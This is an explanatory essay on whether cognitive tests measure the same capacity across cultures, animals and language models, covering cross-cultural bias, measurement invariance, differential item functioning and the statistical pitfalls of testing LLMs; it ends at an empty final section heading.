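# When a Cognitive Test Still Measures the Same Capacity in People, Animals and AI Models

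## What it means for two tests to measure the same capacity

A cognitive test uses a set of tasks to estimate a mental capacity, such as memory, spatial reasoning or the ability to work out what someone else believes. Psychologists wrote most of these tests for people who share a language and a kind of schooling. They have since given them to people in other cultures, infants and animals, and computer scientists now give them to AI models. Researchers usually have to adapt a test for a new kind of subject by translating the questions, replacing pictures with objects or describing objects in text. After each change, the scores may no longer reflect the capacity that the original test measured. Cross-cultural psychologists met this problem early and developed much of the vocabulary for it.

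### Copying patterns in wire, pencil and clay

In 1979 the psychologist Robert Serpell published a study of how Zambian and English children copy patterns. Earlier researchers had found that rural or unschooled African children reproduced patterns less well than other children of their age, with pen and paper or with blocks. Several took this as a sign of a general difference, either in "practical intelligence" or in "cognitive style". Serpell suspected that the scores depended on what the children had practised.

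Serpell tested 8-year-olds in the second grade of primary schools in England and Zambia, as the Laboratory of Comparative Human Cognition recounts in its review *Culture and Cognitive Development*. The children did four copying tasks: mimicking the positions of the experimenter's hands, drawing flat figures with pen and paper, bending strips of wire to match flat wire figures, and modelling solid objects in clay. Serpell chose these tasks based on what he knew of the children's lives outside the laboratory. English children draw a great deal, Zambian children make things out of wire, and children in both countries play with clay and learn skills by watching and imitating the hands of more competent people. So he predicted that the English children would do better at drawing, the Zambian children would do better with wire, and the two groups would do equally well on the other two tasks. If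 something general about the Zambian children's upbringing had held back their perception of patterns, they should have scored lower on all four.

As Serpell had predicted, the English children did better with pen and paper, the Zambian children did better with wire, and the groups did not differ significantly in clay or in hand positions. Serpell also had children in each group work with and without a blindfold, to check the psychologist Mallory Wober's proposal that Africans rely more on touch and Europeans more on vision. Both groups did better when they could see.

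The two reversals are the strongest evidence here, because a general lag cannot easily produce a Zambian lead in wire, and Serpell had named the direction of each difference beforehand. The ties in clay and hand positions are weaker evidence, since failing to find a difference does not show that none exists. Other researchers have found the same kind of reversal with other materials. Irwin, Schafer and Feiden (1974) asked unschooled Mano farmers in Liberia and schooled Americans to sort geometric shapes, and then bowls of rice, by three different features. The farmers struggled with the shapes but sorted the rice about as skilfully as the Americans had sorted the shapes, and the Americans hesitated over the rice much as the farmers had over the shapes. He and van de Vijver (2012), in *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research*, report that a team in South Africa wrote one version of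 a cognitive test with content from Afrikaans culture and another with content from Tswana culture. Children from each culture did better on their own version.

### The basic terms

A researcher who gave only the drawing task would have concluded that English children are better at copying patterns, and one who gave only the wire task would have concluded the opposite. "Copying patterns" is the construct here, the capacity that the test is meant to measure. Nobody observes a construct directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", and the definition also works for animals and machines if we replace "people" with "subjects". The test is concrete and consists of the tasks, the instructions and the scoring rules.

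An adaptation is any change of wording, material, medium, response or procedure that lets a new kind of subject take the test. He and van de Vijver use the word more narrowly, for a version that keeps some items in close translation and replaces others. They place it between adoption, which translates the whole test closely, and assembly, which creates a new one. In their view, an assembled test suits the new group best, but its scores can't be compared numerically with those from the old test, so fitting a test to each group can be incompatible with comparing the groups. Many adaptations also change the modality, which is how the subject receives the task or answers it. Serpell varied both, with children taking in the pattern by sight or touch and answering in wire, pencil, clay or hand positions.

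Performance is what a subject does on a test, and competence is the general capacity that the test is meant to reveal. People can have a competence and still perform poorly, even with familiar material. Cole, Gay, Glick and Sharp (1971) worked with Kpelle rice farmers in Liberia, who know their local plants well and distinguish vine leaves from tree leaves. The researchers showed each person seven leaves of each kind, one at a time, and corrected the person's sorting along the way. People who were told the categories were vine and tree learned the sorting very quickly. Others had to sort the leaves in the same way but were told only that some belonged to a man called Sumo and the rest to a man called Togba. They learned no faster than a third group, for whom the leaves were divided between the two men arbitrarily. The farmers in the second group presumably knew vines from trees as well as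 their neighbours did, but they failed to guess that one man owned the vine leaves and the other owned the tree leaves. The need to make that guess is an example of an auxiliary demand, which is something a task requires besides the capacity it is meant to measure.

### Where bias comes from

In cross-cultural psychology, bias means that differences in scores do not correspond to differences in the underlying capacity. The standard classification, by Fons van de Vijver and his co-authors, sorts bias by its source, which can be the construct, the method or a single item.

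Construct bias arises when the concept being measured differs between groups. Van de Vijver and Tanzer (1997), in *Bias and equivalence in cross-cultural assessment*, give the example of being a good son or daughter. In Western countries the concept centres on love and respect, while in China it also includes supporting one's parents in old age. A Western questionnaire therefore leaves out part of what Chinese respondents mean, and a Chinese questionnaire includes items that have little to do with the Western concept. Better wording will not fix this. A researcher can compare the part that the two concepts share, but has to acknowledge that the measure is then incomplete for one group.

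Method bias comes from how the researcher carries out the study. The samples may differ in schooling, the tester and the subject may understand each other poorly, or one group may know the materials better. In a 1971 study, Deregowski and Serpell had Scottish and Zambian children sort toy animals and vehicles, and the two groups did equally well. When the children sorted photographs of the same toys, the Scottish children scored higher. Unfamiliar material tends to affect every item, so method bias usually shifts a group's average score, which is easy to mistake for a real difference in capacity.

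A single test question has item bias, or differential item functioning, if people from different groups who are equal in the capacity have different chances of getting it right. "What is the capital of Poland?" is easier for a pupil in central Europe than for an equally good geography student in Australia. Translation can also bias an item. Van de Vijver (1998), in *Towards a theory of bias and equivalence*, repeats an example from a comparison of Swedish and English-speaking pupils, who had to say where a bird with webbed feet most likely lives. The Swedish version said "swimming feet", which more or less gives away the answer.

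The Polish question is a good way to find out how many pupils in each country know the capital of Poland. It becomes biased only when someone uses it to measure geographical knowledge in general. Van de Vijver and Tanzer treat bias as a property of a particular comparison, never of the test alone. A test that is biased when comparing Germans with Japanese may be unbiased when comparing Germans with Danes. So a long record of good results with one kind of subject does not justify using the test to compare that kind with another.

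Psychologists disagree about how to classify Serpell's study, whose group averages fit two different accounts. Van de Vijver and Tanzer list it under method bias, which implies that there is one capacity for copying patterns and that unfamiliar material distorts its measurement. *Culture and Cognitive Development* treats the same result as evidence that there may be no such general capacity. If children learn to draw by drawing and to model in wire by bending it, then familiarity is part of what researchers should study, and controlling for it removes the thing that differs.

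### What each level of equivalence permits

Equivalence is the absence of bias, and it comes in levels. Each level supports comparisons that the level below does not.

The lowest level is construct equivalence, which means that the same test, or two different tests, measure the same construct in both groups. Suppose a psychologist wants to study loneliness in Austria and China. She asks people in each country what lonely people feel and do, and uses their answers to write a questionnaire for that country. If both questionnaires measure loneliness, she can ask whether loneliness goes with the same things in both countries, such as poor sleep or living alone. But she cannot say that a score of 30 in Vienna means more or less loneliness than a score of 30 in Beijing.

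The next level is measurement unit equivalence, where one point stands for the same amount in both groups but the scales start from different places. Van de Vijver and Tanzer compare it to the Celsius and Kelvin scales. A rise of ten degrees is the same on both, although the readings differ by 273. At this level a researcher can compare differences within one group with differences within another, such as the gap between girls and boys in two countries, or the gain from a course of lessons. Kelvin readings can be converted to Celsius by subtracting 273, but psychologists hardly ever know the offset between two groups' scales.

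Full equivalence, also called scalar equivalence, requires the measurements for both groups to have the same unit and the same starting point, as when both groups' temperatures are measured in Celsius. Researchers can say that one group scores higher than another on the capacity itself only if the measurements meet this requirement.

Different kinds of bias rule out different comparisons. Suppose two schools give a drawing test before and after a term of lessons. In the first, the average rises from 10 to 14. In the second, where pencils are rare, every child loses 3 points because the tool is unfamiliar, and the average rises from 7 to 11. The children may be equally good at copying patterns, so comparing 14 with 11 would be a mistake. The gains are both 4 and can be compared, because subtraction removes the lost 3 points (as long as the lessons don't also get the children used to pencils).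 Now suppose the unfamiliar tool instead halves each child's score. The second school's average rises from 5 to 7, and the gains can't be compared either. Van de Vijver calls the constant loss uniform bias and the loss that varies with the score nonuniform bias. Uniform bias rules out only full equivalence, nonuniform bias also removes the common unit, and construct bias leaves nothing to compare. Statistical checks exist for each level of equivalence, but a constant loss that affects every item equally is hard to tell from a real difference in capacity.

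For that reason, disputes about test scores can depend on which level of equivalence the scores have. Van de Vijver and Tanzer describe one such dispute over Raven's matrices, a test in which the subject picks the missing piece of a visual pattern. In 1980, Arthur Jensen took differences between cultural groups on this test to be real differences in ability, which assumes full equivalence. Jane Mercer replied in 1984 that the groups were not equally familiar with such tests, so the scores had at most a unit of measurement in common. Both could look at the same averages, and more scores from the same test would not have settled the dispute.

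### Two readings of "the same capacity"

The higher levels all depend on the lowest one, whose least precise term is "the same construct." Psychologists have understood this term in at least two ways.

On one reading, a capacity is a pattern of doing well in certain situations and badly in others, and two tests measure the same capacity if their scores fit into the same pattern. This is close to the view of Cronbach and Meehl, for whom a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the set of laws that connect it to observable behaviour and to other constructs. They imagine a proposed test of proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate at .45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers think he is, at .55 with how much painful electric shocks impair his thinking, and at .68 with an existing anxiety scale. The scores have almost no correlation with social class or career plans,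 though they might if the test measured academic ambition instead. The case that the test measures anxiety depends on all these results together, and on whether the current theory of anxiety can account for them.

The network can link procedures that have nothing in common on the surface. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in the laboratory, although no instrument measures both, because the theory gives the word the same role in each case. Similarly, for Serpell's children, wire-bending in Zambia and drawing in England could count as measures of one capacity if wire scores among Zambian children correlated with the same other abilities as drawing scores among English ones. Adapting a test can even lead researchers to revise their idea of the construct. In another of Cronbach and Meehl's imagined cases, a psychologist finds that vocabulary, arithmetic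 and general knowledge scores correlate, and decides that intelligence is skill with words. Then scores on a puzzle with coloured blocks, explained entirely in mime, turn out to correlate with the same tests, which makes the verbal interpretation look doubtful.

Defining constructs in this way causes two problems. Psychological networks have many gaps, so one network may fit several constructs equally well. People also have to agree on the network before they can agree on what the evidence shows. If one researcher uses "aggressiveness" to mean only open assault and another includes hostility that people keep to themselves, the second can conclude that a test measures aggressiveness while the first concludes from the same results that it does not.

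The other reading is about what produces the scores. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. A mercury thermometer measures temperature because warming makes the mercury expand. On this account, the right correlations are not enough. Among children aged five to ten, shoe size correlates with reading skill, and with vocabulary, arithmetic and most other things that correlate with reading skill, because all of them increase with age. But shoe size does not measure reading skill, since learning to read does not make feet grow. A defender of networks can answer that a complete network would include comparisons among children of the same age, where the correlation would largely disappear. That is a good answer, but it depends on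 someone thinking of the comparison.

The causal account implies that the same attribute must be at work in both groups. Many people who ask whether an ape or a language model has "the same capacity" as a person want something stronger, that both reach answers by the same step-by-step process. The definition does not quite require this, because it concerns variation, and an attribute might explain why some people score higher than others without explaining how any one of them reaches an answer. Still, anyone who wants to know what causes a score will end up studying the process. Cronbach and Meehl also recommended this, noting that a low score on a mathematics test means something different if pupils fail because they misread the questions. The two accounts differ mainly in what would settle a disagreement, which is the actual cause of the scores in the causal account and the fit of the whole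 network in Cronbach and Meehl's.

Equal scores on a test do not show that it measures the same capacity in either sense. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) describes a small computer program, written by Sanghi and Dowe in 2003, that did relatively well on many IQ tests. People who score well on these tests also tend to do well at school and in many kinds of work. The program can only answer test items, so the tests do not measure the same capacity in it as in people, in the first sense.

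Two systems can also match across every situation and still work differently inside. Insertion sort and merge sort, for example, are both methods for putting a list in order. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and slots each into its place among those already in order. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and then combines them. Given the same list of different numbers, of any length, they return the same answer, so someone who cares only about correct answers will find that they have the same ability in every situation. But when a shuffled list doubles in length, insertion sort takes about four times as long and merge sort only slightly more than twice as long. Whether the two programs are equivalent on the first reading therefore depends on whether speed counts as part of the pattern, which the researcher has to decide before comparing them.

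The second reading matters in practice because nobody can test people, animals or AI models in every situation. Imagine two taxi drivers who never get lost. One has a map of the town in her head, and the other has memorised the route between every pair of streets. This difference does not matter for predicting ordinary journeys, and no record of those journeys, however long, would reveal it. But when a bridge closes, the first driver works out a way round, while the second may be stuck.

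## How score comparability is tested between groups of people

To check whether a test works the same way in two groups, psychologists usually start by fitting a statistical model of how ability affects scores to both groups' answers. They then see whether one version of the model can describe both groups. The method doesn't require knowing how people reached their answers, which makes it easy to apply but limits what it can show.

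### The one-factor model

People who do well on one arithmetic task tend to do well on others. The one-factor model explains this with a single latent variable, an unobserved quantity that influences the scores on all the tasks. For each task:

score = intercept + loading × latent variable + error

The intercept is the expected score of someone whose latent variable is zero. Researchers choose where zero lies, often placing it at the average of one group. The loading is how many points the expected score rises when the latent variable rises by one unit. The error term covers luck and, as Wicherts and Dolan (2010) point out in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, any skill that only this task requires.

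Suppose a task has an intercept of 10 in group A and 13 in group B, with a loading of 2 in both. A person with an ability of 5 can expect to score 20 in group A and 23 in group B. The gap is 3 points at every level of ability. If the groups are equally able on average, group B will still average 3 points more, and someone who looks only at the scores will conclude that its members are more able.

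Now suppose the loading is 2 in group A but only 1 in group B. A course that raises everyone's ability by one unit adds 2 points to the scores in group A and 1 point in group B, so it looks twice as effective in group A. With the intercepts still at 10 and 13, the direction of the bias also depends on ability. People with an ability of 1 score 12 in group A and 14 in group B. At an ability of 3, people in both groups score 16, and at an ability of 5, they score 20 in group A and 18 in group B.

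Measurement invariance means that the latent variable relates to the scores in the same way in both groups, so two people of equal ability have the same expected score whichever group they belong to. The groups may still differ in average ability, and researchers are often testing whether they do.

A researcher can't check this with a single task, because a 3-point gap could come from the intercept or from ability. With several tasks, the researcher can use the loadings to work out how large a gap ability should produce on each one. If three tasks have loadings of 1, 2 and 3, and group A leads by 2 units of ability, it should lead by 2, 4 and 6 points. If it leads by 2, 4 and 9, ability does not explain 3 of the 9 points on the third task. This reasoning is not circular, because the researcher can estimate the loadings from how scores on the tasks correlate within each group, without using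 the gaps between groups.

But this check misses bias that changes scores in the same pattern as a real difference in ability. Suppose that unfamiliar materials lower group B's scores by 1 point on the first task, 2 on the second and 3 on the third. Group A now leads by 3, 6 and 9 points, exactly as it would if the test were fair and group A were 3 units more able. No analysis of these scores can determine which explanation is correct.

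### Four steps of invariance

Researchers usually test invariance in steps. At each step they require one more part of the model to be equal across groups.

| Step | What the researcher holds equal | What the step permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which tasks depend on which latent variable | Comparing the general structure of the abilities |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Comparing gains, and differences within each group |
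| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Comparing the groups' averages on the latent variable |
| Strict | The error variances as well | Attributing differences in both the average and the spread of scores to the latent variable |

The metric step corresponds roughly to measurement unit equivalence, and the scalar step to full equivalence. The configural step is weaker evidence of construct equivalence than it may seem. A Western questionnaire about being a good son or daughter could have the same structure in China as in the West and still leave out the care of elderly parents, because analysing answers to the existing questions cannot show that one is missing. Van de Vijver (2011), in *Capturing Bias in Structural Equation Modeling*, therefore recommends adding interviews or group discussions about what the concept covers in each culture.

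The metric step has a similar weakness. It can detect a change in the ratios between loadings, but not one that multiplies them all by the same amount. If unfamiliar materials halved every loading in one group, a model with equal loadings would fit just as well, with that group's spread in ability estimated at half its true size.

Researchers disagree about whether strict invariance is necessary. Many stop at scalar invariance, which is enough for comparing averages when scores are continuous. But cognitive tests often consist of questions with right and wrong answers. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) show in *Does strict invariance matter?* that comparing average observed scores requires strict invariance for such questions and for ratings in ordered categories.

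Under scalar invariance, people with the same ability have the same expected score. But an employer or a school psychologist knows the score and wants to infer the ability. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that the same score can imply different expected abilities in different groups, even when the test is strictly invariant. Suppose that ability accounts for 80% of the variance in scores in both groups, and that one group's average ability is one standard deviation lower. If two people have the same score, the one from the lower-scoring group then has an expected ability 0.2 standard deviations lower, or 3 points on an IQ scale, because high ability is rarer in that group and a high score there is more likely to be partly due to luck. With a more reliable test, where ability accounts for 95% of the variance, the difference falls below one IQ point.

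### Deciding whether a step has failed

Each added restriction makes the model fit the data a little worse, if only by chance, so the researcher has to decide whether the loss of fit is too large. The traditional measure is chi-square, which grows as the averages and correlations in the data move further from those the model implies. If chi-square rises by more than chance would explain, the researcher rejects the restriction. However, the result depends heavily on sample size. A trivial difference in one loading is enough for rejection in a sample of tens of thousands, and a serious difference can go unnoticed in a sample of a hundred.

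Researchers therefore also use indices that depend less on sample size. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's complexity, and lower values are better. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which the tasks are unrelated, and its best value is 1. Based on simulations, Hu and Bentler suggested in 1999 that a CFI above 0.95 and an RMSEA below 0.06 indicate a good fit. Many researchers accept a step if the CFI falls by no more than 0.01.

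These cutoffs are conventions, and they work best for models like those in the simulations. They apply to the fit of the whole model, which one badly biased task among many may hardly change. They also don't show how many points the bias adds to or takes from a group's scores, which matters to a school that uses them. To find the source of a misfit, researchers look at modification indices, which estimate how much chi-square would fall if a particular loading or intercept could differ between groups.

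Many researchers have skipped the scalar step. Wicherts reviewed 110 invariance studies published in psychology journals in 2005 and found that only 27 had tested the intercepts. Of the 69 studies whose abstracts described the test as invariant, only 16 had ruled out intercept differences. Later evidence suggests that the omission matters. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) reports 174 new invariance tests on data from psychological studies. Only 26% reached scalar invariance, and 58% failed completely.

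### Differential item functioning

To check individual questions, test makers usually look for differential item functioning, or DIF. They match people from two groups on ability and compare how often the matched people get the question right. In most cases, they measure ability by total test score.

Here is an invented example with 170 people in group A and 130 in group B.

| Total score | Group A: right / wrong | Group B: right / wrong | Odds in A | Odds in B | Odds ratio |
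|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 / 20 | 20 / 40 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Middle | 40 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| High | 56 / 14 | 20 / 10 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Overall, 68% of group A and 46% of group B answer the question correctly. Part of this gap exists because more people in group A have high total scores. But within each row, people in group A still have twice the odds of answering correctly that people in group B have. The odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones.

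The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the rows into one odds ratio. For each row, the researcher multiplies the number of right answers in group A by the number of wrong answers in group B, then divides by the number of people in the row, which is 100. This gives 8, 8 and 5.6, or 21.6 in total. The researcher then does the same with the wrong answers in group A and the right answers in group B, which gives 4, 4 and 2.8, or 10.8 in total. The combined odds ratio is 21.6 / 10.8 = 2. A fair question would have a ratio close to 1.

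A single ratio can hide bias that changes direction. If group A had twice the odds among low scorers and half the odds among high scorers, the two could cancel out. Logistic regression avoids this by estimating an equation:

log odds of a right answer = a + b × total score + c × group + d × total score × group

If group is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the three score levels are numbered 0, 1 and 2, the table gives a = −0.69, b = 0.69, c = 0.69 and d = 0. The coefficient c is group A's constant advantage, a factor of 2 expressed as a natural logarithm. A nonzero d would mean that the advantage depends on the total score. In the factor model, c works like a difference in intercepts and d like a difference in loadings.

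Both methods depend on the total score being a fair measure of ability, although it comes from the same questions that the researcher wants to check. Suppose a person in group A can expect to get 6 questions right on a ten-question test. An equally able person in group B can expect only 5, because the wording of five questions makes them harder for group B. A researcher who matches people on total scores will compare the person from group B with less able people in group A who also score 5. The person from group B will do worse than they do on the five badly worded questions and better on the other five. The researcher will find that half the questions favour A and half favour B, but will not be able to tell from these results which half is unfair. If the wording had made all ten questions harder for group B to the same degree, the researcher would have found no DIF.

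A common remedy is to remove the suspicious questions from the total, match people on the new total and repeat the analysis. This works if most of the questions are fair. A researcher can also match people on a different test, but then has to assume that the other test is fair.

### A Dutch intelligence test

Wicherts and Dolan describe a case in which a careful study missed a large bias. The RAKIT is a Dutch intelligence test for children, with twelve subtests and instructions entirely in Dutch. In 2004 Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues examined whether it suited the children of immigrants. They tested the questions with the Mantel-Haenszel method, compared the factor loadings, and checked whether the scores predicted school grades equally well for each group, but they did not test the intercepts. They found little bias by any of the methods they used and concluded that the test was highly,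 though not perfectly, valid for immigrant children.

Wicherts and Dolan reanalysed the scores of 196 children from the Dutch majority and 131 children of Moroccan or Turkish descent, all about seven years old. Their model, which had four latent variables, fit well at the configural and metric steps but clearly worse when they required equal intercepts across the two groups.

Most of the bias came from a vocabulary subtest, Verbal Meaning, on which the groups differed by 2.26 standard deviations. Two other subtests, Analogies and Quantity, depended on the same latent variable. That variable could have produced such a large gap only if Verbal Meaning's loading were about twice as large as theirs, but its loading was smaller. Something else had lowered the minority children's scores, and the most obvious explanation is that many of them were not native speakers of Dutch. The Learning Names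 subtest, which used names from Dutch fairy tales, showed a much larger gap than Memory Span, although the two had similar loadings on the same latent variable. A storytelling subtest showed a smaller bias.

Together, the three subtests lowered the minority children's scores by 13.8 points, or about 7 IQ points. Dutch authorities used fixed cutoffs, such as an IQ of 70 or 85, to select children for special education, so an error of this size could send a child to the wrong kind of school.

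The earlier DIF analysis may have missed this because of the matching problem. If a researcher matches children on their vocabulary score and then checks each vocabulary question, they won't detect a disadvantage that affects the whole subtest. They can detect it only by comparing vocabulary with other subtests.

Verbal Meaning, like the question about the capital of Poland, is biased only when it is used to measure something broader. A teacher could still use it to find out which children need help with Dutch.

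The same method has been used to study the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century. In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues examined five intelligence tests and found that they were not invariant across generations. The higher scores therefore do not simply reflect an increase in the abilities the tests are meant to measure. Later generations may, for example, be more familiar with certain kinds of question.

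### Partial invariance

When a few loadings or intercepts differ between groups, researchers often let those few differ and keep the rest of the model equal, which is called partial invariance. The fair tasks link the two groups' scales, so researchers can still estimate the difference in ability and the size of the bias. Wicherts and Dolan obtained their figure of 7 IQ points this way. They estimated the ability gap from the fair subtests, used the loadings to calculate the gap expected on each biased subtest, and subtracted this from the actual gap.

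It is hard to know which tasks are fair. In the earlier example with loadings of 1, 2 and 3, group A led by 2, 4 and 9 points. A might be 2 units more able, with the third task biased against B by 3 points. Or A might be 3 units more able, with the first two tasks biased in B's favour by 1 and 2 points. Both explanations fit perfectly. Researchers normally choose the first because it involves only one biased task, which is reasonable if bias is rare.

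Wicherts and Dolan had the same problem with Learning Names and Memory Span. From the scores alone, they could not tell whether Learning Names was too hard for the minority children or Memory Span was too easy. They chose the first explanation because of the Dutch fairy tales in Learning Names. That reason is persuasive, but it comes from the subtest's content, not the statistics.

Another approach is to let every loading and intercept vary slightly between groups. This avoids sorting the tasks into fair and unfair ones, and it suits studies of many countries, where exact equality is unlikely. *Approximate Measurement Invariance* explains that the method pulls each group's estimates towards the average, which makes researchers less likely to detect a large difference.

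### Is invariance necessary?

If most tests fail the scalar step, either most comparisons between groups are unsafe or the requirement is too strict. Researchers who compare values and attitudes across countries have argued about which is true. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, argue that the requirement is too strict, because many failures come from the arithmetic of scales with fixed endpoints rather than from differences in how people understand the questions.

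On a scale from 1 to 10, the standard deviation can be as high as 4.5 in a country where the average answer is 5.5. Where the average is 9.5, it cannot exceed about 2.1, because hardly anyone can be far from the average. This also limits how much answers to different statements can vary together. The loadings can then differ between two countries simply because people in one agree more strongly with the statements. Something similar happens when an ability test is so easy for one group that nearly everyone gets full marks.

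Welzel and colleagues also argue that a score for values need not reflect a latent variable. A researcher can define it as a combination of several attitudes, much as an index of social status combines income and education. The parts of such an index need not correlate in the same way everywhere. Welzel and colleagues would test comparability by checking whether the scores relate to other variables as expected, which is close to Cronbach and Meehl's idea of a network.

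Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reject all of this. They dispute that values are indices of this kind. They also point out that factor models exist for answers in ordered categories. These models treat each answer as a range on an underlying scale without endpoints, so they can recover a strong relation between questions even when most answers are near the top. Third, they object that checking scores against other variables already assumes that the scores are comparable. If people in democracies tend to choose higher numbers on any scale, average scores for "tolerance" will correlate with democracy across countries, and a researcher may take the correlation as proof that the scale works. The paper also gives two examples in which ignoring a lack of invariance substantially distorts the conclusions.

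Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) answer in *Against the Mainstream* with a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration of the effect of fixed endpoints. The effect is a good reason not to assume that a failed invariance test means people understood the questions differently, but it does not make the scores comparable. When most people in a country are near the top of the scale, a small difference in their answers may reflect a large difference in attitude. The effect also does not easily explain the Dutch results, because an endpoint makes gaps between groups smaller, and the vocabulary gap was too large.

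Some psychometricians reject the requirement on other grounds. They argue that a difference between groups can vary from question to question and still have a meaningful average, as long as everyone answers the same questions. A drug can likewise have an average effect even if it helps some patients more than others. If a researcher removes the questions on which the groups differ unusually, the rest may no longer cover what the test was designed to measure. Partial invariance can even mean comparing Poland with Germany on one set of questions and Poland with Austria on another.

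This argument is strong when the questions define what people want to know. If two countries agree on a list of things that every ten-year-old should be able to do, the average over the list is a fair summary, even if the gap between the countries varies widely from item to item. The argument is weaker for a test of general ability. The average gap over all twelve RAKIT subtests is a real difference in test performance, but it includes points that children lost because they did not know names from Dutch fairy tales, and calling it a difference in intelligence requires a reason to count those points.

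In *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, Bratt argues that invariance is valuable but not always necessary. Bratt took answers to questions about trust from 546,954 people in 39 European Social Survey countries and compared simple averages with scores from a model of approximate invariance. The two were practically indistinguishable at the country level. This suggests that the more complicated method often makes little difference when describing large groups. But both sets of scores came from the same answers, so a bias that affected all the questions in a country would appear in both.

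### Equal parameters and different processes

A test can pass all four steps even when the groups use different methods to answer it. The loadings, intercepts and error variances describe how scores change as ability changes, and different methods can produce the same pattern. For example, suppose two groups of children multiply large numbers in their heads. One group pictures the beads of an abacus, and the other recites the steps of a written method. If longer numbers are harder for both groups and practice helps both by the same amount, the parameters could be equal for every problem. A researcher would need other evidence to detect the difference in method. The researcher could ask the children to talk while they calculate, which might disrupt the reciters more.

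A test can be invariant across two groups without measuring the intended capacity in either. For example, a researcher could analyse children's shoe sizes together with their vocabulary and arithmetic scores in two countries. If children grow and learn at similar rates in both countries, shoe size may have the same loading, intercept and error variance in each. It would then be invariant, even though it reflects age rather than any mental skill.

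## What happens when these tests are applied to language models

The methods for comparing groups of people all start from a table with a row for each person and a column for each question. To compare people with language models, which are programs trained to continue text, a researcher has to decide what each of the models' rows stands for, and the choice changes what the statistics mean. Researchers have filled these rows with repeated runs of one model, runs with different prompts (the text that gives the model its questions and instructions), and runs in which the model plays different imaginary people.

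### What counts as a respondent

The easiest way to collect 20 sets of answers is to give one model the test 20 times. Models usually choose each word partly at random, so the answers will differ. But these differences come only from chance, since every run draws on the same learning, whereas 20 people differ because they have learned different things and have different strengths. The 20 runs are more like one person taking the test on 20 mornings, with no memory of the earlier ones, than like 20 people taking it once.

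Analysing such runs as if they were independent people is a mistake known as pseudoreplication, as Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, points out. Suppose a researcher tests six models 20 times each. The models' average scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the runs of each model have a standard deviation of 3 points around that model's average. The researcher wants to know how far the overall average is likely to be from the average for all models of this kind. Treating the 120 runs as independent gives a standard error of about 0.95 points. The correct value is more than four times as large:

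√(10²/6 + 3²/120) ≈ 4.1

Running each model 1,000 times would shrink only the second term, and the result would still be about 4.1. For estimating the average across models in general, the 120 runs are about as informative as 6.5 independent ones.

Lin recommends either averaging each language model's runs or using a statistical model that accounts for which runs came from the same language model. The second method needs about 20 language models to work well. With fewer than five, the results should be treated as describing only the models tested. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how stable a model's score is.

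Repeated runs of the same model are a poor basis for factor analysis, because the method needs respondents who differ in ability and the model's ability is the same in every run. If random errors on one task are unrelated to errors on another, task scores will be almost uncorrelated across runs, and the researcher will find no factor, however able the model is.

Varying the prompt produces larger differences, but these come from the wording. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of the field, describes studies of how GPT models judge moral dilemmas. The models seemed to have human-like preferences, such as saving more lives, but many of these preferences reversed when Oh and Demberg relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". If each prompt is treated as a respondent, a latent variable describes how different wordings affect the model.

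Treating each model as one respondent is closest to the human case, since models differ from each other in lasting ways, but it is difficult to get enough models. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) analyses the answers of 29 models to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Confirmatory factor analysis, the usual way to test invariance, was impossible because 29 respondents provide too little information about how 428 questions relate to each other.

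*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fits a statistical model with three latent variables to 5,055 language models' answers to 858 questions. The paper names the variables quantitative reasoning, procedural commonsense and misconception resistance. The questions that depend most on the first variable come from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Those for the second come from HellaSwag, where the task is to choose how a description of an everyday scene continues, and those for the third come from TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions. But each set also has its own format, so the variables may instead reflect differences in how well the models handle those formats. Subject matter and format change together in these data, so the answers alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The 5,055 models are also probably not independent, since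 developers make many public models by modifying a few widely shared ones.

### Imaginary people

A researcher can also have a model play many different people by giving it personas, which are short descriptions such as "a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio". Personas can produce a dataset of any size, but the correlations between their answers depend on what the model has learned about which answers go together in people, and models tend to exaggerate these correlations.

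*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compares personas simulated by 28 models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans, on 52 questions about attitudes. The personas' attitudes were much more tightly linked than real people's. Studies of workplace questionnaires have found the same. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares 37 models with 263 employees, and a follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), reports an average correlation between answers to different questions of 0.36 for the typical model and 0.22 for the employees.

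A model could learn how traits go together in people and still apply that pattern too uniformly. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* supports this explanation. The researchers gave 14 models 272 people's answers to one questionnaire and had the models predict the same people's answers to six others. The predictions had the same pattern of correlations as the real answers, but stronger ones, even after the researchers corrected for noise in the human data.

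These studies also show why a similar factor structure should be compared with what chance would produce. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, *Plausible but Not Valid* reports that the models' loadings matched the employees' with an average congruence of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match, but chance alone would produce about 0.76. The match for a questionnaire about work performance was lower but clearly better than chance. Even there, the match is evidence that the models know how employees describe their work, and it doesn't measure the models' own performance at work.

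### Chatbots on a chemistry test and an entrance exam

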